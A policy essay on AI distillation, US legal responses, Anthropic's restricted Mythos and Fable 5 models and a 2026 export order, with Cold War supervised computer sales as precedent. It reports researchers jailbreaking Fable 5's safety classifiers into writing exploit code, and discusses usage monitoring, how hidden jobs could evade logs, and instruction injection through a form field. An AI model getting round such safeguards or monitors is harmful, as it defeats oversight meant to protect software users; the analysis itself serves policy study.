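American computer-fraud law punishes unauthorised access to a computer. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that this law may fit such campaigns better than trade-secret law, because they allegedly used fraudulent credentials to get around access restrictions. Because the theory depends on how the customer gained access, it would probably not cover a verified customer who signed up honestly and then trained a model on the answers. In a lawful API channel,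 the developer would therefore have to rely on its contract.

Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer sells its model's answers to customers, so any single answer is hard to call a secret. IAPS argues that a model's capabilities, extracted in aggregate, may qualify, but concedes that this would be a novel interpretation. Toner raises the narrower possibility that a company using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might have acquired a trade secret by improper means. IAPS later asked Congress to state in law that distillation campaigns are connected to trade-secret theft, which suggests that current law is uncertain.

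Export controls do not currently cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). The government can still put a company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that bars it from buying controlled American goods and technology without a licence. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy, but they do not have to prove theft.

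A separate law from 2022, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft that threatens American security or economic stability. It is therefore subject to the same doubt about whether a model's answers are secrets. In April, a House committee voted 43 to 0 to approve a bill that would avoid this problem by creating a separate category, the "model extraction attack". Officials would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would publish their names. The officials would then vote on adding those companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze the companies' assets but would not have to.

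### Arguments over punishment

IAPS bases its case for government action on incentives. The Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service, and went ahead because losing an account mattered very little compared with what they gained. Resellers earn more by selling more access. No American developer can change these incentives alone. IAPS also argues that the matter is more than a commercial dispute, citing Chinese military procurement of systems that use DeepSeek's models.

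Just Security proposes raising the pressure in stages. Washington would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If the copying continued, it would bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training. It would freeze their assets only as a last resort. At each stage, it would state what the companies had to do to have the measures lifted. The proposal also exempts discussions of AI safety and risk from the Entity List restrictions, so that a penalty for copying would not end scientific contacts that both countries want.

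Zhipu's record gives some reason to doubt the first stage. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026. The list limits what American companies may sell to Zhipu, and Anthropic was already refusing to sell to it. Restrictions on computing power might hurt more, but Beijing could respond by withholding critical minerals, a risk Just Security acknowledges.

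Toner agrees that distillation is a serious concern but opposes rules aimed only at it. American developers also lose secrets to hackers and to their own employees, and those routes can expose model weights. Staff looking for distillation have less time to look for Chinese use of the model in cyberattacks. She also warns that tighter monitoring would wrongly flag legitimate customers. Academics often train models on the output of commercial ones, and she reports that people largely accept this unless the researchers are building a commercial competitor. Industry groups have complained that the House bill would burden cloud companies with compliance work.

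A ban on training with another company's output would be too broad, because it would have covered two well-known American research models. Researchers at Stanford built Alpaca, and researchers at Berkeley built Vicuna, by training on output from OpenAI's GPT models or on conversations with them. Fudan University cites both models in defending distillation as normal practice, and asks why the same method becomes theft when a Chinese company uses it.

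Fudan's other example is weaker. Fudan counts the American company Cursor's use of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to build a programming model as a case of Americans distilling a Chinese model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, and Cursor trained them further, which is different from collecting answers from a closed model against its developer's terms. Cursor did, however, fail to mention Kimi when it launched the product.

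The charge of double standards also covers how American companies got their own data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Just Security replies that authors can sue in American courts, that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that the government's security interest does not depend on whether American developers behaved well. This reply is reasonable for covert campaigns, but it does not justify the same treatment of a university that pays for a model's answers and publishes its method.

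### What a permission would have to define

A permission for API access could let the customer train a named model on the answers for a stated internal task, but not sell that model or train a general-purpose one. This would be better than forbidding all training on the answers, which would be simple to write but would exclude harmless uses. The shipping company might want to train a small model on a few thousand of the American model's answers, so that it could sort customs forms by type on its own computers, and that model would be useless for anything else.

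The word "competing" is harder to define. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using an OpenAI model to help train a smaller one that coordinates AI agents on programming problems. Meituan's main business is unrelated to OpenAI's, but software that organises programming agents is close to what American developers sell. A definition based on the customer's industry would allow this project, while one based on what the finished model can do might forbid it. The second definition is safer for the American developer, but somebody would have to test the finished model.

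The volume limit should apply to the ultimate owner and count use through all accounts and resellers together. The contract would also have to specify whether the customer receives the model's written reasoning or only its final answers, since the reasoning is especially useful for training. A research exemption could allow a fixed number of answers for work intended for publication. It would need a rule on publishing the answers themselves, because anyone could train on them once they were public.

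A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection for training begins. The ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Closing an account stops new answers, but the customer keeps the old ones and any model it has trained on them. The contract could require the customer to delete both if it broke the rules, and to keep training records that an inspector could check. A Chinese company would be reluctant to show those records to an American competitor, so the two sides would have to agree on an inspector before the customer sent its first request.

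## The Mythos models: a refused Chinese request and an American export order

Anthropic sells most of its Claude models to any customer in a supported country who meets its ownership rule. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not offer to the public in any country because the model was too good at breaking into computers. Chinese institutions use much of the software that Mythos could break, so they had a new reason to want access to an American model. Two months later the US government cut foreigners off from the next Mythos models, on the theory that letting someone use a model can be an export.

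### A skill that serves attackers and defenders

Large programs contain flaws that their makers have not noticed. Defenders and attackers do the same work to find one. A defender then reports it so that the maker can write a fix, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get into a computer. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. ChinaTalk reports that one flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old and that Mythos also wrote the fix.

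Just Security considers the exploits more important. Writing one used to take skilled people a long time, and attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws. Mythos could write exploits without human help, potentially within minutes or hours of finding a flaw. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a fix, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Most of the claims about Mythos came from Anthropic, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, independently judged it a "step up" from other frontier models.

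Other developers were likely to reach the same level soon, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. The founding partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic set aside $100 million in free use for them and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026). The Trump administration had reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 members.

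None of Glasswing's members was Chinese. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China, translated by ChinaTalk, complained that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use the same open-source software and operating systems in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could learn of a flaw and repair it quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find it themselves and would stay exposed for longer.

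This is only partly true of open-source software. When the maintainers of a library such as FFmpeg publish a fix, a company in Shenzhen can install it as easily as one in Seattle. But the Chinese company gets no advance warning. It also gets no help with software that only Chinese customers use, because Glasswing members have little reason to examine it.

### The request in Singapore

A representative of a Chinese think tank approached Anthropic officials at a closed-door meeting in Singapore and pressed them for access to Mythos. The New York Times first reported the request, and Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relayed the story. The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial meeting that often prepares the way for formal talks, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. Anthropic refused,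 reportedly on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

The exchange alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may be right, but such meetings are held partly so that think-tank researchers can raise ideas of their own. If the representative simply asked for access, Anthropic never had to consider a narrower proposal, such as a supervised scan of one hospital's software.

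Officials in Beijing also saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg before Xi Jinping's planned September visit to the United States. According to The Next Web, which relayed the report, the officials were drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions on American AI companies. A government with that fear would want to examine the model whether or not it cared about hospitals. Washington therefore had trouble telling whether Beijing wanted help with defence or a chance to inspect a potential weapon, and Beijing might well have wanted both.

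### Four ways to help a rival's defenders

Suppose a hospital group in Chengdu keeps its patient records in a system that combines open-source libraries, an American database and a local supplier's program. A flaw in any of them could let a criminal lock the records and demand a ransom. An American developer with a model like Mythos could give the group direct access to the model, run supervised sessions for the group, share only the flaws and fixes it finds elsewhere, or do nothing.

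Direct access would protect the hospital best, because its security staff could scan the whole system, including the local supplier's program, and rescan it after every update. But someone could use the same account to search for flaws in an American hospital's software, and the staff could save the answers to train another model. Logs would be less useful for detecting misuse here than at the shipping company in Ningbo, where misuse would look nothing like the usual customs forms. Hospitals in Chengdu and Chicago may run the same database, so a request to find its flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

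In a supervised session, the developer's engineers would run the model on code supplied by the hospital, then give the hospital a report on its own system with suggested fixes. The hospital would get nearly the same protection, though only as often as it could arrange a session. It could not use the model on other organizations' software or collect answers in bulk. It would still learn about flaws in components it shares with American hospitals, and Chinese officials could demand the report, so the developer should warn the makers of those components first.

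In a supervised session, the hospital's code would also show an American company where the hospital is weak. Chinese regulators already object to sensitive data reaching American models, so they might prefer that a neutral country run the sessions. Washington would then have to trust the neutral operator. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US government had worried that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos was too close to China.

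Sharing only flaws and fixes requires no access to the model. A Glasswing member that finds a flaw in the database tells the database's maker, which sends the fix to all its customers, including Chinese ones. No one would examine the local supplier's program. Sharing flaws and fixes reveals little about how the model works, but the timing matters. If Chinese authorities learned of a flaw a week before the fix came out, their intelligence services would have a week to use it against everyone else. If they learned of it when the fix came out, they could exploit only systems whose owners were slow to install the fix, as any attacker can today.

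Doing nothing gives the rival no new capability, and the hospital gets no help beyond the fixes that makers publish anyway. The hospital could buy more software and services from Glasswing members, as Just Security suggests, but this would increase dependence on American companies, a dependence Beijing dislikes. Just Security also expects exclusion to make Chinese developers try harder to catch up, including through distillation. If they succeed, the refusal will at most have delayed them, though defenders elsewhere would still have benefited if they had used the delay to repair their systems.

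Sharing fixes as they come out seems the easiest to defend, since it protects Americans who use the same software. Supervised sessions would make sense for software that only Chinese hospitals run, because a flaw in that software could not be used to break into an American hospital.

MacCarthy and Schonander concede that Chinese institutions might benefit from using the latest American models for cyber defence. But they want to keep the subject out of the government talks on AI because it has become "politically radioactive" in Washington, a phrase they take from the industry analyst Paul Triolo. That judgement of American politics in July 2026 is hard to dispute, given the reaction to a request that Anthropic had already refused. It applies much less to publishing fixes, which software makers do every week.

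### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released the next Mythos model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

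Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He described the result as close to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts.

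At 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one named company at once, without a general rule or public comment. From then on Anthropic needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to give any foreign national access to them.

The order covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, wherever they lived. A British bank in London, a Canadian programmer in Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees all lost access. Rozenshtein points out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report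 in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

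Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that customers' automated work stopped halfway through and that some companies switched to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for indirect use as well. An American firm's sales software might call Fable through the API without anyone choosing it, and a foreign employee who used that software would be using a controlled model.

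More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that weekend asking the government to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later rose to nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter and argued that the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Other researchers pointed out that Chinese developers and government-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. She saw no fix that would leave the model equally useful to defenders.

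Anthropic's later tests support the experts' factual claims. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order kept from China's military a capability that a Chinese model already had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the tests cover only the technique in Amazon's report. The government could reasonably worry that somebody would find a broader one.

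Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had of military-intelligence use, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted.

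On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, writing in a second letter that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the institutions on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the original order.

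Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would also block more harmless programming requests.

### What stayed restricted, and by whom

From 30 June, American export law required no licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Lutnick announced that day that Anthropic no longer needed one for the export or transfer "of the Mythos or Fable models", and he expressly included deemed exports. His post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, does not support MacCarthy and Schonander's statement of 14 July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American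 users.

Access to Mythos 5 nevertheless remained narrow. On 30 June Anthropic reported that it had restored the model for the American organisations approved on 26 June and was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The next day it said that access to both models was back, but Android Authority reported that Mythos 5 would stay limited to trusted Glasswing partners. It is unclear when the foreign partners regained access.

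Anthropic itself was therefore restricting access to Mythos 5 after 30 June, as it had before the order, and consulting officials about whom to add. MacCarthy and Schonander were probably right about who could use the model in mid-July, but "the government restricts it" describes informal influence as if it were legal control. The influence was real. Anthropic had just promised officials early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for their tests, and had seen how quickly they could shut a model down.

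The end of the order did not give Chinese companies access to either model. Anthropic's sales rules still excluded them from Fable 5, and its choice of partners still excluded them from Mythos 5.

### Is using a model an export?

The order was based on the assumption that Anthropic exports a model to a Chinese citizen in Shanghai when the model answers her question from an American server. If that is correct, Commerce can decide who abroad may use any American model just by writing to its developer.

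BIS had long taken the opposite view of ordinary software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it found that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the order was issued. In January 2026 the House had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests that most members of the House thought BIS lacked that authority.

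The order's effect depends on what Commerce meant to control. Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the easiest fit, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API, so controlling them would affect only staff who handle them.

Commerce could instead have controlled certain answers from the models. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and an answer that explains how to build a controlled radar part might qualify. Just Security favors this approach, arguing that a foreign adversary does not need the weights if it can get a missile's guidance code by asking the model. But Lutnick's order covered the two models as a whole, and Mayer Brown notes that it named no controlled item that the models would help anyone build.

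That leaves access to the running model, which is what the order cut off. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such access counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable's users never see its weights, design or source code.

The government could reply that distillation lets a user extract the model's abilities from its answers, so access amounts to release after all. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing an ordinary program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. A patient engineer can do this, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation is also laborious and imperfect. The comparison is persuasive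 for a single user, but less so for a developer that collects millions of answers.

Commerce's second legal ground was a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for using the regulation, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreigner. A letter about Chinese users alone would have fitted the regulation better, although Commerce would still have had to show that access to the models counted as an export.

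The Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered closed weights but not open weights, which anyone could already download. If it had still been in force, Anthropic might have needed a licence to copy Mythos to a data centre abroad, but not to let someone in Shanghai use the model. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it had "stifled American innovation", and thirteen months later imposed a much broader control on two models by letter.

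Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, as The Next Web (2026) and Mayer Brown report. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court probably had little left to decide. A developer that wants to sell API access to a Chinese business can therefore still argue that it needs no licence, but BIS may disagree and could stop the sale by letter the same day.

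### Approval by name

The list of 26 June is the closest the US government has come to licensing the use of an AI model customer by customer. Lutnick named the institutions and the version they could use. Anthropic described the institutions as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which roughly indicates what the access was for. Anthropic could monitor their use on its own servers. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

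Once Commerce had approved an institution for the list, its foreign employees could use Mythos 5 too. Anthropic therefore did not have to check the nationality of every user, and Commerce in effect trusted the employer to supervise its staff. Under the wording that Axios quotes, access extended to a Chinese engineer at an approved American bank but not to a British engineer at a London hospital.

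It also meant that for four days approved institutions could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer one, Fable 5. Officials could vet a hundred institutions in two weeks, but not everyone who wanted Fable 5. Licensing by name suits a small number of large organisations and a model that its developer already keeps from the public, but it would not work for a public chatbot.

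RUSI asks who sets the tiers in any such arrangement, what published criteria they use, and what recourse those excluded have. Lutnick's letter left these questions largely unanswered. It referred to "trusted partners" and "appropriate safeguards", but Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had satisfied the government. Institutions could not tell what would get them added to the list or removed from it. European governments, whose companies were waiting for access, were already uneasy about depending on decisions in Washington.

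Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted standard process for judging a model's risks, so officials resort to blunt tools. Anthropic has proposed one part of such a process, a scale for scoring jailbreaks that it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work those attacks need, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first measure, since weaker models could do the same. A permission could state in advance which score suspends access and which ends it.

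The same kind of list could in principle include the Chengdu hospital group. The Commerce Department would name the group and the purpose, and Anthropic would have to make an exception to its ownership rule. The hospital would be foolish to depend on daily access that a letter could end in 90 minutes. A single supervised scan would be less risky, because the hospital could keep the fixes even if the US government withdrew permission the next day.

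## Supercomputers sold under supervision

In June 2026, the Commerce Department approved named customers for Mythos 5, all of them American. Half a century earlier, the US government had approved sales of some powerful computers to named customers in the Soviet Union and China, on condition that Western staff could watch how the machines were used. Those sales show how much supervision a rival will accept and how much that supervision can detect.

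A large computer of the 1970s could forecast the weather or help find oil, and with a different program it could help design a nuclear weapon or break a code. The United States and its allies therefore controlled computer sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they had founded in Paris in 1950. By the end of the 1980s it had 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and they added computers in 1958, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). A government that wanted to sell a listed machine for civilian use had to ask the other members for a one-off exception, which the United States could veto.

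### Engineers in Soviet computer rooms

In 1970 the United States vetoed a British sale of two computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow. Edward Heath, the prime minister, raised the matter with Richard Nixon, who approved the sale in May 1971 on condition that Britain enforced safeguards against military use. The historian Mario Daniels describes the negotiations in *Safeguarding Détente*, reprinted in 2024 by DAAD, the German academic exchange service.

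A secret American memorandum of March 1974 turned the Serpukhov terms into a policy. It set a threshold of 32 million bits per second for a computer's processing data rate, a rough measure of speed. Buyers of anything faster, and of some slower machines, had to accept safeguards in the sales contract. Daniels lists five that the Americans used in different combinations:

- The seller's staff inspected the computer, every month for the largest machines, and reported to their own government.
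- The buyer recorded every computation and handed the records to the local American embassy, for intelligence analysts to study.
- The seller reduced the computer's power if it exceeded what the stated task needed.
- The contract limited the stock of spare parts, because a computer of that period would eventually break down without them.
- In exceptional cases, the seller's engineers stayed on site for years.

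IBM accepted such terms in March 1975 for a 370/158 computer at the Kama River truck factory, which was to be the largest in the world. The machine ran at 44 million bits per second. Resident engineers would have access to it at all times for three years, and IBM would report every month on how the factory used its computing time. Monthly inspections would continue indefinitely.

Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, wanted two of the same machines to handle bookings for the 1980 Olympics. American officials refused in September 1975 because they thought the system was too large to safeguard. A year later they licensed a smaller IBM machine that ran at 24.5 million bits per second. The engineers had to stay for at least three years, and longer if bookings still made up less than 75 per cent of the computer's use.

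The companies paid for the supervision. The British manufacturer spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year on the Serpukhov safeguards, and a British delegate to CoCom calculated that ten years of quarterly inspections could cost more than the profit on a sale. IBM was also uncomfortable about asking its employees to carry out surveillance.

By 1977 there was no known Soviet breach of these contracts. Control Data, another American manufacturer, told Congress this, and even a Pentagon report that criticized the safeguards alluded to the lack of known breaches. But the same report pointed out that the seller had to report violations by its own customer, which gave it a reason not to look very hard for them. The Soviet bloc also obtained computers without any supervision, including smuggled mainframes and supercomputers listed in ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

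### The weather computer that Moscow did not get

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Hydrometeorological Center in Moscow. The machine ran at 723.5 million bits per second, more than 16 times as fast as the Kama computer. The centre was one of three main hubs in a United Nations weather network, along with Washington and Melbourne, but its Soviet computer had a sixteenth of the power of the one at a regional centre in Montreal. The American weather agency expected the sale to improve the data for its own forecasts.

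Control Data offered the strictest supervision yet. Two employees would live in Moscow and keep the only copy of the operating software's code. The computer would halt if anyone ran unapproved system software, and staff in the United States would monitor it over a communications line.

A group of 26 government experts unanimously rejected the plan in June 1976. They feared that Soviet users could secretly run jobs of a tenth of a second each, too short to detect, which would add up to a militarily significant calculation. The panel that considered Serpukhov in 1971 had been much less strict. It thought that diverting less than about a quarter of the computer's capacity, over two years or more, would not be worth the effort of hiding it.

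Control Data replied that stealing ten hours a month in this way would take 12,000 jobs a day, which would be easy to spot in the logs. The arithmetic is right. At a tenth of a second per job, ten hours would take 360,000 jobs, or 12,000 a day over a month of about 30 days.

The experts had reason to abandon the old percentage, because a quarter of a Cyber 76 equalled about four entire Kama computers. But ten hours on the Cyber 76 would have done nearly as much work as a quarter of a month on the Serpukhov computer, so Control Data's example was close to the amount that had worried the earlier panel. The company's answer was therefore strong against thousands of separate jobs but weaker against a secret calculation hidden inside a weather program. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a paper by American and Russian computer specialists, acknowledged that logs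 record who ran a program and for how long, but that this is not enough to identify the problem it was solving.

The Commerce Department refused the licence in June 1977. Time magazine called the decision sound at the time, noting that the Pentagon used an earlier Control Data model to interpret satellite data and decipher intercepted codes.

The panel behind the Pentagon report, led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, also argued that Soviet programmers and technicians would acquire know-how simply by working with advanced computers, and that nobody could take this knowledge back. Better logs would not have addressed this concern. CDC disagreed with the panel, arguing that a computer was an application of technology and did not teach its user how to build one.

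### China accepts a technician

China would not allow the kind of inspections the Soviet Union accepted. In September 1975 American officials refused to let Burroughs sell China a B-7700 computer because they considered it too sophisticated. According to Gong, the machine had so many possible uses that it would have needed strict on-site checks. That December, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told Deng Xiaoping that the United States did not sell computers capable of ten million operations a second to either China or the Soviet Union.

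Control Data's Cyber 172 was intended only to process seismic data in the search for offshore oil. American officials classed it as a medium-range computer, though it was far larger than any computer capitalist companies had yet sold to China. French companies had signed the contract, and France pressed Washington to approve it.

The US government first asked for a guarantee that the computer would stay in official use at the seismic centre for at least three years. Control Data instead proposed a service agreement, with one technician on site for 18 months and possible visits afterwards. The Chinese buyer agreed in principle, but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer. It also supplied a letter about the intended use in place of the formal statement that the US government usually required.

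The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and Control Data delivered the computer in September 1979. Gong reports no breach, but a technician with limited access might not have noticed one. American officials described the approval as a gesture of support for China's new leaders after Mao's death, so they did not judge the safeguards on technical grounds alone.

### A Cray for the monsoon

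India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, even though India was not a communist country. After a year of deadlock, negotiators tentatively agreed in December 1986 on safeguards for a $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The two governments signed the agreement in October 1987, along with guidelines for later computer sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

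India bought a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer from the United States. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records a member of India's upper house asking whether American reluctance to sell the stronger X-MP/24 had forced the choice. The X-MP/14 had one processor and four million words of memory, according to NCMRWF, the forecasting centre that began using it in March 1989. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* describes a larger American version with four processors, twice the memory and a peak of 941 million calculations a second. India's single processor would have managed roughly a quarter of that speed.

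*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer remained under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. Cray officials later maintained that the safeguards had worked, citing Indian newspapers' complaints of "American highhandedness" when aeronautical engineers could not use the machine, according to a press report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). This shows that the restrictions kept some people out, but the account comes from the seller and cannot show what the approved users did.

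### Ordinary computers catch up

By the early 1990s, American rules required a detailed safeguard plan for computers rated at 195 million theoretical operations a second or more. Guards and passwords kept unapproved people out, and staff inspected the usage logs every day. This supervision was practical while a few companies built a few hundred supercomputers and knew where each one was.

Manufacturers then began building fast computers from ordinary chips. Goodman and colleagues noted that customers had bought over a million transputers, British chips designed to work in groups, and that tens or hundreds of such processors would fit in a suitcase. IBM was advertising that a cluster of its workstations had replaced a Cray X-MP at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. India had received an X-MP only a few years before. Goodman and colleagues recommended loosening controls on any technology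 that had sold 100,000 units, unless there was a compelling reason not to.

In 1995 the American government defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 2 billion operations a second. According to an official review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security a few years later, single chips were expected to pass that speed by early 2000. Although the government could keep raising the limit, it had no way to inspect every office that owned a fast computer.

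Governments also loosened the controls for political reasons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom's members agreed to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union benefited later, when Control Data received a licence in 1990 to sell it six mainframes for $32 million, for use in studying the safety of civilian reactors. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990) reported the company's claim that they were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there.

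### Which safeguards suit an API

With an API, the computer never leaves the developer's country. Goodman and colleagues considered a similar arrangement the hardest to divert, in which a government would run a computer in a NATO country and foreigners could visit it or use it remotely. The owner could cut them off in a conflict. A developer can cut off an API customer within minutes, whereas withholding spare parts from a computer in Moscow might have taken months to stop it. The developer can also keep logs without paying engineers to live abroad.

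API logs reveal more than supercomputer logs did, because they can include the text of each request. But suspicious requests are harder to identify, because ordinary use is more varied. A weather centre runs much the same programs every day, while an ordinary business may ask a model to write a contract and repair its software on the same day.

An old Commerce Department document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, requires a fictional customer to vet users, keep logs for two years and admit inspectors at short notice. It also restricts "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Someone who only enters a bank transaction into an approved program does not have such access.

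A developer could make the same distinction under verified API access. The shipping company in Ningbo would get a customs-form program built on a model. Its clerks could enter cargo details but not write their own instructions to the model, which would exclude most other tasks. A clerk could still type an instruction into the cargo description box, so the program should accept only short entries and return only a completed form.

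A developer could also offer a weaker model, just as Intourist got a smaller computer when officials thought the first choice was too powerful. Goodman and colleagues wanted Russian users to start with a small installation and receive upgrades each year if they kept to the agreement. An API customer could earn a higher request limit or a better model in the same way, which would give it something to lose by cheating.

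None of these measures prevents distillation, the use of one model's outputs to train another. Weather forecasts produced on a Cray never helped the buyer build another Cray, so Bucy's objection about know-how is stronger against API access than it was against the Cyber 76. An open-ended programming service would give the customer a great deal worth copying, while a service that returned only completed customs forms would give it little.

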